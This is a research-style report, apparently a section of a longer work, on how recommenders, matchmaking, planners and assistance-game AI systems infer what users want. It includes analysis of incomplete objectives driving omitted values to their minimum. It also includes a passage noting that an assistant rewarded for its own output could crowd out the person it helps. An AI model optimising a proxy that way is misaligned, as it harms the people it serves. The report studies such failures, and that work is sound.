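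There are two kinds of content. Everybody spends longer on the tempting kind, but some users get more value from the other kind. These users can change what they are offered by refusing the tempting content, though each refusal costs them whatever they would have got from it. Suppose that other people's behaviour has led the algorithm to offer tempting content by default. Refusing it is then worthwhile only if the user's horizon, roughly the number of future interactions they take into account, is greater than

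$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

where $r_a$ is the value to the user of the tempting content and $r_b$ is the value of what they prefer. If these are 8 and 10, the user has to look more than five interactions ahead. If the tempting content is worth 9, they have to look more than ten ahead, because the eventual improvement is smaller and takes longer to repay the cost. Anyone with a shorter horizon accepts the tempting content every time, and the algorithm keeps offering it.

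Shirali found that a signal requiring a little effort, such as an extra click on a button that only registers a lack of interest, reduces this burden. Suppose the values are 8 and 10, people stay twice as long with the tempting content, and the effort of clicking subtracts 1 from the value the user gets. The required horizon then falls from 5 to 3.5. These results are purely mathematical and assume that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm has accurate information about how users behave.

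The matchmaking in Activision's white paper estimates skill but does not learn what kind of match each player enjoys, so players can influence it only by changing how good they appear to be. Some die on purpose to get easier opponents, which players call reverse boosting, and Activision tries to design its skill measure to resist this. Labelled playlists give players an easier and more honest way to show what they want, since they can pick the kind of match directly.

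### When other players shape the behaviour

A player's behaviour also depends on the opponents they face. *Match experiences affect interest*, the study in which weaker opponents reduced churn more than fair matches did, followed more than 262,000 players of *Everybody's Marble* through about six million matches. It compares each player with themselves at different times and adjusts for changes that affect everyone at once. This rules out some alternative explanations, such as that people who get weak opponents are more loyal to begin with, but not causes that vary from day to day within one person, such as tiredness.

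The study also found that churn rose when players met much stronger opponents, and that the effect of losing streaks depended on the player's level. If staying shows what people want, most of them want to play somebody weaker. But the weaker player in each match then faces someone stronger, so the operator cannot satisfy everybody. Activision's results fit this, since the top tenth of players returned more often when looser limits gave them weaker opponents.

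In *Arc Raiders*, a shooting game from Embark Studios, players who meet can cooperate or fight, and the matchmaking tries to group friendly players together and aggressive players together. In July 2026 Embark began testing changes to make this sorting more consistent, and warned that searches for a match might take longer. GamesRadar+'s *Arc Raiders makes matchmaking even friendlier as players continue to leave* reports that Embark had separated the sorting for people playing alone, in pairs and in threes earlier that month, so players could fight alongside their friends without ending up in violent matches when they played alone.

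Embark has also said that it no longer treats self-defense the same as starting a fight. When it did, a peaceful player who shot back could have been placed with more aggressive players, and then had to shoot back more often. The player's record would have suggested a growing taste for combat when they were trying to avoid it, and more data of the same kind would have reinforced the error.

The game was losing players while Embark made these changes. That is only weak evidence that people disliked the sorting, since players leave for many reasons and Embark said it was acting on player feedback. Some may also have liked the better matches but disliked the longer wait.

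### Are vocal players representative?

Operators can fairly reply that behaviour is better evidence than complaints. Only a small, self-selected group of players posts about matchmaking, while game logs cover everyone. In Activision's results, only the top tenth of players clearly did better with looser matching. If those players are also the most likely to post, almost everyone posting on a forum could oppose skill-based matchmaking even though most players benefited from it.

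This is a good reason not to set matchmaking by counting angry posts, but whether it describes *Call of Duty* is less clear, because Activision's experiment did not measure who complains. The Windows Central writer was not an expert who wanted weaker opponents. Logs cover all players, but they record what people did, not what they wanted, so inferring preferences from them has every weakness of the three premises. Surveys of randomly chosen players would partly avoid both problems. Activision runs surveys, but its white paper does not report whether players in the two halves of the 2024 test answered differently.

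Skilled players are a minority, but they can also be right about their own interests. They quit less and returned more when Activision loosened the matching, so by the company's own measures they preferred it. The usual settings keep more people playing overall by giving skilled players matches they like less. That is a conflict even if nine in ten players are better off. Activision argues that the best players would eventually suffer too, but this depends on the compounding effect, which its test was too short to show.

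## Planning tools that leave out what users care about

Players seldom tell a matchmaking system what they want, so its operator has to infer it from whether they keep playing. People do ask a planner for something specific, such as a route to the airport or a weekend in Seville. But a request leaves out much of what the person cares about, so a planner can fulfill it perfectly and still produce a plan they would not have chosen.

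### From a request to a plan

A planner needs the request in a form it can compute with, which usually has three parts. The goal is what must be true at the end. Hard constraints are conditions that every acceptable plan has to meet. The cost function gives each plan a number, such as its length in minutes, and the planner searches for the plan with the lowest one:

$$\min_{\pi} C(\pi) \quad \text{such that } \pi \text{ reaches } G \text{ and meets every constraint in } H$$

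Here $\pi$ is a plan, $C(\pi)$ is its cost, $G$ is the goal and $H$ is the set of hard constraints.

Suppose a visitor asks for a day that includes a museum and lunch, costs less than 40 dollars and ends at the airport by six. The museum, the lunch and the airport make up the goal, and the budget and the deadline are hard constraints. The visitor didn't say what the plan should minimize, so the planner minimizes travel time, the default its designers chose. The plan with the least travel may put lunch at half past ten because there is a café next to the hotel, even though the visitor would happily have walked ten minutes further to eat at one.

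*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) gives the example of a household robot asked for a cup of tea. In the paper's model, each action requires certain conditions and changes certain facts about the world. The model counts every action equally, so the best plan is the one with the fewest actions. The robot therefore uses the nearest tea leaves, which are poor ones left at the bottom of a cupboard, although the user hoped for good tea.

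Mechergui and Sreedharan call a stated goal misaligned if at least one plan would achieve it without achieving what the user really wants. Most everyday requests are misaligned in this sense, since there is nearly always a bad way to carry them out. Whether the cost function favours the bad way matters more, as when the poor leaves are closest. Mechergui and Sreedharan attribute omissions from the stated goal largely to users' mistaken expectations of the planner.

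The missing preference can be added as a hard constraint or as part of the cost function. If good leaves are a hard constraint, a robot that cannot find any will make no tea. If leaf quality is part of the cost function, the robot will trade it against the number of steps, so somebody has to decide how many steps good leaves are worth. The robot may then still serve bad tea when the good leaves are far away.

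### What an incomplete objective can cost

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a machine that keeps optimising an incomplete objective. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the machine's objective counts only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum below which it cannot fall.

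Their first theorem shows that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the machine's objective will be at its minimum. If one were any higher, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to improve an attribute that the objective includes.

The main theorem says when this becomes a disaster. Write $U(s)$ for the person's utility in state $s$, and $C(s) \le 0$ for the limit on resources. Both functions are continuous and increase with every attribute. Now take the states that are possible and give the person a utility of at least $u$:

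$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

Suppose this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every $u$. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Then optimising any fixed, incomplete objective that is continuous and increases with each attribute it counts eventually pushes utility down to any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without compactness, this guarantee fails for at least one such objective.

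For example, a traveller might have ten hours to divide between sightseeing, $s$, and rest, $r$. The traveller's value is $\ln(1+s) + \ln(1+r)$, so each extra hour of either is worth less than the one before, but the planner counts only $s$.

| Hours of sightseeing | Hours of rest | Planner's score | Value to the traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 3.30 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.58 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 3.30 |
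| 10 | 0 | 10 | 2.40 |

Moving the first three hours improves the trip, because the traveller was seeing too little. Moving the next three cancels that gain, and moving the last two leaves the traveller much worse off than at the start. The planner's score rises throughout, so nobody could tell from the score when the changes stopped helping.

Rest ends at its minimum of zero, as the first theorem predicts, so the loss stops there. If the formula allowed negative rest, representing a debt of lost sleep, value would be −2.12 at $r = -0.99$ and would fall without limit as $r$ approached −1.

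Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. One is to stop the machine from changing anything its objective omits. This is safe but can be useless. In a full ten-hour day, a planner that has to preserve eight hours of rest cannot add any sightseeing. The other is to let the person revise the objective along the way, so that it always includes the attributes that matter most at that moment. They prove that this improves the outcome if the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the person to react. In the travel example, the person would step in when rest had fallen to five hours.

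### Assumptions that real tools break

Real planners violate several of these assumptions, mostly in ways that limit the damage. A route planner compares a finite number of routes and then stops, and the trip ends when the driver arrives. Many omitted attributes are tolerable even at their minimum, as when a drive has no scenery. They do not always compete with the objective, since the fastest road sometimes has the best view. People also do not always want more of everything. For example, a traveller who has slept enough does not want more sleep.

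Hard constraints can also protect something the cost function leaves out. If the planner in the example had to leave at least four hours for rest, it would stop at six hours of sightseeing, where the value is 3.56, almost the best possible. This would work even though the planner still counted only sightseeing, but somebody would have to think of rest in advance. The theorem is therefore a warning about strong, unsupervised optimisation, and it doesn't predict how often ordinary planners go wrong.

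### Trip planners and tired travellers

Language models can now plan trips from ordinary conversation, and explicit requirements are no longer the main obstacle. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods based on exact solvers pass more than 97 per cent of the tasks in TravelPlanner, an early test built around such requirements. Newer tests focus on preferences that users don't state. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) calls a preference implicit if the user knows it but the assistant cannot find it out without asking.

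*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 153 conversations about travel in China, in which the traveller's needs or circumstances changed between messages. Each model also received a profile of the traveller, with details such as pace, budget and mobility. The model had to produce itineraries timed to the minute or, when appropriate, ask a question or report that no plan was possible.

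Fixed rules checked whether each itinerary was feasible, met the explicit requirements and suited the profile. Four language models then played the traveller and rated each activity for factors such as tiredness and time pressure. The table shows five of the models tested, with 1 as the best score. The last column measures whether itineraries still met earlier wishes after later changes.

| Model | Feasible | Explicit requirements | Profile preferences | Simulated experience | Earlier wishes kept |
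|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.75 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scored at least 0.95 on dates, hotels, party size and budget, but only 0.39 on comfort and pace. Nearly all of its valid plans (99 per cent) had a problem with pace, such as a crowded schedule, too little rest or a tight connection. This looks a lot like the sightseeing example, with a full itinerary leaving too little time for rest.

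A failure rate of 99 per cent also makes it unclear whether any busy trip could pass. Across the 18 models, feasibility scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.88, but simulated experience scores ranged only from 0.48 to 0.52. Either every model plans equally tiring trips or the simulated travellers barely distinguish a good trip from a bad one. Chen and colleagues had people check a sample of the ratings but acknowledge that a language model cannot feel tired and that real travellers still need to test the plans. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and later ones may do better.

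When a traveller's needs changed over several messages, Gemini 3.1 Pro coped at first, but by the fourth message its score for keeping earlier wishes had dropped to 0.71. When bad weather or a closure forced a change, it chose the right kind of response 90 per cent of the time but scored only 0.60 for meeting the new requirements. *TravelEval* (2026) likewise found that newly added preferences were a bottleneck. A traveller may therefore state a preference clearly and still get a plan that ignores it, because the planner loses track of it during the conversation.

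### Amazon's delivery routes

Amazon's delivery drivers frequently change the order of stops that software gives them. They do this partly because they know which roads are hard to navigate in traffic, where they can park and which stops go well together, according to MIT News' *Last-mile routing research challenge awards $175,000 to three winning teams*. In 2021 Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, a competition to build software that plans routes the way experienced drivers do.

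*2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the competition's data, which came from 9,184 routes that drivers had completed in 2018 around Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Chicago and Boston. Competitors received 6,112 of the routes, and Amazon held back the other 3,072 for the final test. The average training route had 148 stops and took about eight hours, less than half of which was spent driving. Competitors could see the travel time between each pair of stops, the parcels and delivery windows, and the order in which the driver had visited the stops. Amazon labelled each training route as high, medium or low quality, based on driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity. All the test routes were high quality.

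An entry scored well by matching the driver's order of stops and got no credit for a quick route. The formula multiplied two measures of difference from the driver's order, so a perfect match scored zero, the best possible score. One measure used only the order of stops, and the other also used the travel times between them.

In *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021) explain how their winning entry worked and compare several ways of ordering the stops on 1,107 high-quality training routes. Amazon had divided each city into small planning zones, and an average route passed through 20 of them.

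| Order of stops | Average driving time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | not reported | 0.915 |
| Fastest possible | 181 minutes | 0.070 |
| Fastest that finishes each zone before the next | 187 minutes | 0.049 |
| Zones in an order learned from other routes | not reported | 0.020 |
| Zones in the driver's own order | not reported | 0.005 |
| The driver's route | 204 minutes | 0 |

The program therefore mainly learned the order of the zones. For each new route, it found the past route from the same depot that had the most zones in common and copied that driver's zone order. It also used a pattern in the zone labels: drivers tended to sweep through a row of zones and then come back along the next row. The program allowed routes that broke these patterns but penalized them. When it chose between finished routes, breaking one of the simpler zone-order rules counted as much as 25 minutes of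 extra driving.

In the final test, this approach scored 0.0248 (lower is better). The runners-up, who also grouped stops by zone, scored 0.0353 and 0.0391. Competitors had 12 hours of computing time to learn from the data, but the winners used less than two minutes and no neural network. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023), an attempt to learn the drivers' cost function from the same data, also found the zones to be key information.

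It is much less clear whether the zone order reflects what drivers want. They were adjusting routes that Amazon had proposed, and Amazon never released the proposals, so Cook and colleagues could not tell how much of the pattern came from the drivers and how much from Amazon's planning software. The 23-minute gap in the table is between the drivers' routes and the fastest possible ones, so it does not measure how far drivers departed from Amazon's plans. The way warehouses sort parcels and load vans may explain part of the gap.

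The data also contained few repeated streets or stops, which made it hard to learn anything about particular places. So the winning entry was probably weakest at capturing the local knowledge, such as where to park, that inspired the competition.

A planner that copied drivers perfectly would leave out what customers and employers care about. By the estimated travel times, the drivers' routes missed 647 delivery windows across roughly 163,000 stops, and when Cook and colleagues added the windows to their full set of rules, the resulting routes matched the drivers' less closely. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) criticizes the competition for ignoring the total cost of a route, which matters to companies.

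### Departures through habit or error

A driver who ignores a plan may also be wrong. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, studied 1.4 million package deliveries in Shanghai and found that couriers tended to prefer shorter distances to quicker routes. The distance to the next stop mattered most, particularly when the route was complicated or traffic was heavy. Departing from the computed route made trips longer than the predicted best, especially for inexperienced drivers.

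Always going to the nearest stop is an easy rule, but it can waste a lot of time. Suppose a courier on a long, straight street has one stop 1 km to the east, another 4 km to the east and a third 1.5 km to the west. Under this rule, the courier goes 1 km east, 2.5 km back west and then 5.5 km east, for a total of 9 km. Starting with the western stop would reduce the total to 7 km.

A courier who goes out of the way for easy parking will be rated inefficient by a planner that doesn't account for parking, so a longer trip does not prove that the courier made a mistake. The Shanghai result is more convincing evidence of mistakes because the losses were greater among inexperienced couriers. If local knowledge explained most departures, the newest couriers would presumably have the least reason to depart. Amazon tried to address the problem by having competitors imitate only high-quality routes,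 but productivity was one of its criteria for quality, so the selection might have excluded the routes of a driver who always chose slower, pleasanter ones.

### Boston's school start times

Boston's school buses serve several schools each morning, so the city's 125 public schools start at different times, mostly around 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30. In 2017 the school district asked a team from MIT to redesign the bus routes and then the start times. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes both projects. The new routes needed 530 buses, compared with 650 for the routes staff planned by hand. The district cautiously removed 50 buses in the first year, saving about $5 million, and the average pupil's ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

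Start times were harder, because moving one school changes which buses can serve the others. Working out full bus routes for every possible timetable would have taken far too long, so the team used a proxy for transport costs:

$$\sum_{S,S'} c(S, t_S, S', t_{S'})$$

Here $t_S$ is the starting time of school $S$, and $c$ is low when one bus can easily serve both schools one after the other. The program picked a few schools at random, found their best times while keeping the others fixed, and repeated this until nothing improved. It could also include the district's other aims, which Joichi Ito of MIT listed as more sleep for high-school pupils, getting younger children home before dark, support for special needs, lower costs and greater equity.

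The new timetable promised large gains. According to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), the share of secondary pupils starting after 8 a.m. would rise from 27 to more than 94 per cent, and the share of elementary pupils leaving after 4 p.m. would fall from 33 to 15 per cent. In *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), published in The Regulatory Review, law professor Ellen Goodman writes that about 54 per cent of pupils in every major racial and ethnic group would start between 8 and 9 a.m. Under the old timetable, only 39 per cent of white pupils, the group with the best times, started in that hour. She puts the possible savings at up to 15 million dollars.

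Families with young children bore much of the burden. The plan changed the times of 84 per cent of schools and moved 17 elementary schools by two hours or more, some of them from 9:30 to 7:15. A school day that starts so early can end before 2 p.m., and the children then need care for the afternoon. At one YMCA, care for two children from 3:25 to 6 p.m. already cost more than $700 a month. GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017) reports that officials had moved elementary schools earlier to keep transport costs down, and that parents said this would shift the cost of after-school care to them. Ito's list of aims includes neither childcare nor keeping the changes small.

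The School Committee approved the policy unanimously in December 2017. Thousands of people signed a petition against the new times, and about 200 opponents went to a committee meeting. On 22 December the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the timetable. In a letter that WHDH printed in *Boston Public Schools announce they will not change school start times*, he admitted that the timetable had disrupted family schedules more than the district intended.

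The MIT team noticed that most of the critics at the meeting came from wealthier parts of the city. Yet the Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, also opposed the plan, arguing that parents of colour more often had low-paid jobs with inflexible hours. The district's analysis had found no link between the time changes and race or income. Both claims could be true, since the same two-hour change is harder on a parent who can't leave work early or pay for childcare.

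Withdrawing the plan also had drawbacks, because high-school pupils kept their early starts and elementary schools still started later in richer neighbourhoods. Goodman suggests that the team could have run the program again with more weight on stability, accepting some loss of equity, and that tools for exploring such trade-offs might have helped. Michelle Wu, then president of the city council, in effect proposed a hard constraint that no school should have to change its start time by more than an hour from one year to the next.

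### Plans that several people share

Any school timetable for Boston would have disappointed somebody. In the district's survey, parents and staff most often preferred a start between 8 and 8:30, but starting every school then would have required far more buses. Bertsimas and colleagues found that even a small increase in satisfaction was expensive. Parents at the same school also disagreed, and officials said it was "mathematically impossible" to please them all. The survey was also imperfect, because fewer people responded at schools with more disadvantaged pupils.

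Defenders of a shared plan can therefore fairly point out that some users would have been unhappy with any alternative. But this does not justify how a particular plan distributes the losses. Two timetables might disappoint the same number of families, one by 20 minutes each and the other by two hours each.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether language models can handle such differences, using 650 simulated trips for groups of two to six people. Each traveller had private preferences, classed as must, prefer, avoid or reject, and more than three-quarters of the groups had at least one clash. The travellers did not volunteer their preferences, so the model had to ask about them and then propose a compromise. Fairness was the least satisfied traveller's score as a percentage of the most satisfied traveller's. If those scores are 6 and 12, the plan is 50 per cent fair, regardless of the other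 travellers' scores.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro discovered 64 per cent of the preferences, while none of the other eight models found more than 31 per cent. Its plans also scored highest for fairness, at 54 per cent. No model's plans passed all nine checks of practical details, such as transport and lodging, more than 12 per cent of the time. A language model that judged the conversations gave GPT-5.1 the second-highest mark, 85 out of 100, but GPT-5.1 found only 31 per cent of the preferences. A planner can therefore appear to handle a discussion well without learning most of what the group wants.

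These models had to commit to a single final plan, whereas a real group could object and ask for another. The test also deducts a point when a group splits in two for part of the trip, the same penalty as for breaking one traveller's "avoid" preference. Cheng and colleagues included this penalty because splitting up makes planning easier. But some groups would gladly split up, with the early risers climbing a hill while the others sleep in.

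## Systems that learn the user's goal while they act

A planner that minimises travel time will keep doing so no matter how often the driver turns off towards the coast. Another design treats the driver's goal as unknown. The system's fixed objective is to help the driver, and it uses the driver's actions to infer what would help.

### The assistance game

Researchers study this design through the assistance game, a model in which a system helps a person whose goal it does not know and must infer. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out its best-known form. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward at each step:

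$$r_t = R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the actions of the person and the robot, and $\theta$ stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a belief, meaning a probability for each possible value of $\theta$, and updates it by Bayes's rule after each of the person's actions:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) \propto b_{\text{old}}(\theta) \cdot P(a^H_t \mid s_t, \theta)$$

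The last term is the probability that somebody with goal $\theta$ would act that way.

Suppose a player in a building game is making either a wall or a path, and a helper program starts by treating the two as equally likely. Players choose stone for 70 per cent of their blocks when building a wall and 30 per cent when building a path, and gravel for the rest. If the player's first block is stone, the probability of a wall rises from 50 to 70 per cent. After four stone blocks in a row, it is about 97 per cent.

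The robot's reward is the person's reward, so it has no separate score to raise at the person's expense. A conflict can still arise if the robot's belief about that reward is wrong, because this report defines conflict using the system's own estimates of outcomes. The model also assumes an operator who wants to help. A company that earns more from long sessions could use the same inferences about users to prolong them.

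The shared reward gives the person a reason to make their goal easy to infer. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.49, making two staples has the highest immediate value, 1.02, compared with 1.00 for one of each. But the robot would respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9, and to one of each by making 50 of both, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.02 in the first step and gains them 4.1 in the second.

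People who know that a system is learning from them may behave differently from people who are just doing a task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this with simulated people who steered a robot around a grid. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, which taught the robot little about the rest of the grid, while an instructive one visited both valuable areas. Across 500 randomly chosen goals, robots that had learned from instructive demonstrations did better afterwards. Real users may teach less deliberately, and a system designed to treat their actions as lessons could infer too much from a casual choice.

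### Acting or asking

After the first stone block, the helper is 70 per cent confident that the player wants a wall. Suppose that building the right thing is worth 10, building the wrong thing costs 10, and a question costs 1 and always gets a correct answer. The two options are then worth

$$\text{act: } 0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 10 = 4, \qquad \text{ask: } 10 - 1 = 9$$

so the helper should ask. With confidence $p$, acting is worth $20p - 10$, which exceeds 9 only when $p$ is above 0.95. The helper should still ask after three stone blocks, when its confidence is about 93 per cent, but not after four.

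These thresholds depend on how disruptive a question is, how reliably the player answers, and how easily a mistake can be corrected. A question in the middle of a fight might subtract 7, leaving asking worth 3, less than acting. If the player answers wrongly one time in ten, asking is worth 7, and acting is better above 85 per cent confidence. Easy correction also favours acting. If replacing a mistaken wall with a path subtracts 3 in total, a wrong guess is still worth 7, and acting at 70 per cent confidence is worth 9.1. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) extends the assistance game to conversations of this kind, including a version where the user can correct the assistant after it acts.

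Eric Horvitz of Microsoft argued for similar reasoning in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software can take the next step. Horvitz recommended, among other things, that the software account for uncertainty about the user's goals, weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting, resolve important uncertainties through dialogue, and consider the user's attention when timing help. He also wanted users to be able to start and stop the help directly.

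Horvitz's main example was LookOut, a program that read an e-mail message and could offer to put a meeting in the user's calendar. Besides acting or asking, such software can do nothing. With the payoffs above and a payoff of zero for doing nothing, it should do nothing if the chance that the user wants help is below 10 per cent, ask if it is between 10 and 90 per cent, and act without asking if it is above 90 per cent. In an assistance game, this calculation also covers the rest of the session, because an answer given now can improve later decisions.

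### Building in Minecraft without knowing the target

Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in the building game *Minecraft* with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person sees a transparent blueprint of a house and builds it on a small grid, while an assistant works on the same grid without seeing the blueprint. Placing or breaking a block correctly earns the pair a point, and doing so incorrectly loses one.

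Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning, but the assistant learned to do almost nothing. Early in training most of its blocks were wrong, and the shared reward also depended on the person's actions, so it rarely got a clear signal that a particular action had helped. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks improved matters slightly, but its objective would again conflict with what the person wants. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this change is dangerous because the assistant could gain by placing the blocks itself and keeping the person from building.

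Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. One neural network takes in everything that has happened so far and produces four outputs: promising actions for the assistant, an estimate of future reward, the probability of each type of block at each location in the finished house, and the person's likely next action. During training, the program searches through possible sequences of moves by both builders. It cannot look up the reward for a move, so it averages over the predicted houses:

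$$\hat{R} = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\,\hat{p}(\theta \mid h)$$

where $h$ is the history of the session. The program then trains the network on the moves that the search preferred and on what the house and the person's actions turned out to be. After training, the assistant does just as well without the search.

Laidlaw and colleagues also built two assistants by imitation. The first learned to predict a builder's next action and acted only when its confidence was fairly high, much like code-completion tools. They trained the second further on recordings of a skilled human assistant. The table shows results with two simulated builders that had not built the test houses in training.

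| Simulated builder | Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| First | Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| First | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Second | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Second | Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Second | Also imitates a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
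| Second | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built a house five times each. After a practice build, they worked alone, with the assistant that imitated a human, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its helpfulness at an average of 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. The way AssistanceZero learned from corrections impressed participants. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

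This is good evidence that a program can infer a detailed goal from a person's actions, without instructions. But the researchers chose the house, and its blueprint never changed, so nobody in the study decided what to build as they went. Success also meant less work for the person, but somebody who plays *Minecraft* because they like placing blocks might not want an assistant to build a quarter of the house, even if every block is right. The experiment's reward has no term for that pleasure, so an assistant trained this way cannot learn that the player would rather build alone.

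### Recognising a player's plan

Games have used simpler forms of goal inference for years. In *Roles that Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition with Planning Can Play in Games*, Freedman and Zilberstein (2018) distinguish three tasks. Activity recognition turns low-level events, such as button presses, into descriptions of what the player is doing. Plan recognition identifies the sequence of actions those activities belong to, and intent recognition predicts the player's goal or next move. By then, researchers had built programs that recognised strategies in the war game *StarCraft* and predicted where players would hide in a shooting game.

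Freedman and Zilberstein proposed connecting recognition to planning, so that a character continually revises its own plan as it learns more about the player's. In their example from factory research, a robot hands a worker a screw after the worker picks up a screwdriver. In a game, a friendly character could notice which enemies the player is targeting and deal with the others. If the player retreats, it could cover them or leave with them, depending on whether it could survive the fight.

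An enemy could use the same prediction to block the player's plan. This may serve a striving player better, since an enemy with a fixed pattern becomes dull once the player has learned it. To decide whether the game should help, a designer therefore needs to know both the player's immediate aim and what kind of game the player wants.

A game that infers a player's goal can also make the player's choices matter less without the player noticing. Freedman and Zilberstein suggest that an open-world game could predict where a player is heading and move the next story event there. They call this an illusion of choice, though one that lets players explore by whatever route they prefer. It would suit players who want the story without having to search for it, but disappoint those who want their choice of route to matter. The paper proposes uses for the technique and reports no experiments with players.

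### Generating levels from behaviour

A program can also infer a player's lasting traits, rather than predict their next move, and build new levels to suit those traits. *Beyond Asking*, the source of the level-editing procedure mentioned earlier, describes a system that does this in a shooting game. A language model reads a written record of a session and scores the player from 0 to 1 on four traits: skill at dodging, eagerness to collect rewards, aggression, and readiness to use special abilities. A second program then generates a level from the scores.

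The record includes what players could have done as well as what they did, because someone who collects two rewards may have ignored fifty others or taken the only two available. To check the scores, the researchers created computer players with preset traits. Across 90 test sessions, the rank correlation between the true traits and those inferred by the language model GPT-5.6-sol averaged 0.70, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly. A statistical method trained on 210 labelled sessions reached 0.77.

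Eagerness to collect was the hardest trait to infer, with a correlation of 0.43. In the standard levels, rewards came mostly from destroyed enemies, so players who fought little had few chances to collect anything. When the researchers supplied rewards regardless of fighting, the correlation rose to 0.92, so the language model could infer the trait when players had enough chances to show it. Similarly, a game that stops offering puzzles to a player who once skipped them may never detect that the player has come to like them.

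In a test with five computer players of different skill, four survived levels based on their inferred traits, the same number as with their true traits. Three survived when every level was made easier, and none survived levels based on another player's profile. Each player tried each kind of level only once, but the fact that none survived with a mismatched profile suggests that the inferences mattered.

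In a pilot study, twelve people each played a standard level and filled in a questionnaire, then played one level generated from their behaviour and another generated from their answers. The language model gave all twelve a higher average score on the four traits in the behaviour-based level than in the standard level. With the questionnaire-based level, some scores rose and others fell.

These scores do not measure enjoyment, and the study did not test whether the difference was statistically significant. The model that supplied the profile for one of the two levels also judged the results. The questionnaire was also a weak comparison because it asked people how they played, with statements such as "I prioritize survival first", rather than how they would like to play. A cautious player who wanted to become bolder could not say so in either condition. The pilot therefore compares two ways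 of measuring play style but does not show which level people would have chosen.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Every inference in an assistance game depends on the probability that a person with a given goal would act in a certain way. Suppose that path builders in the earlier example actually use stone for 60 per cent of their blocks, not 30. After four stone blocks, the probability of a wall should be 65 per cent, but the helper still calculates 97. It therefore builds a wall without asking, although acting is worth about 3 and a question, which would have exposed the mistake, is worth 9.

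The problem is hard to remove because a system has to separate people's mistakes from their preferences. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that each update depends on the whole strategy the model attributes to the person, not just on the observed action. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal their robot expected people to be, it did best with an intermediate setting. The robot learned nothing from people's actions when it expected them to be random, and when it expected perfection, it could not distinguish between the many goals that would lead to the same optimal route.

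One response is to learn from data how people err. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human builders. Two of them assumed that people choose nearly the best action. These two predicted real actions very badly and finished at least 96 per cent of a house within five minutes, compared with 42 per cent for real people. Assistants trained with them performed worst. A model that only imitated people predicted their actions best but built too slowly, because its small errors accumulated. A model that combined imitation with planning finished 44 per cent in five minutes, and the researchers used it to train the assistant in their human study. This combined model needed recordings of only 18 building sessions by five people.

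That success was possible because Laidlaw and colleagues had given the five people the blueprints and could therefore see which blocks were mistakes. An operator watching ordinary play usually knows neither the player's goal nor which actions are mistakes, and the result by Armstrong and Mindermann described earlier shows that the two cannot be separated from behaviour alone.

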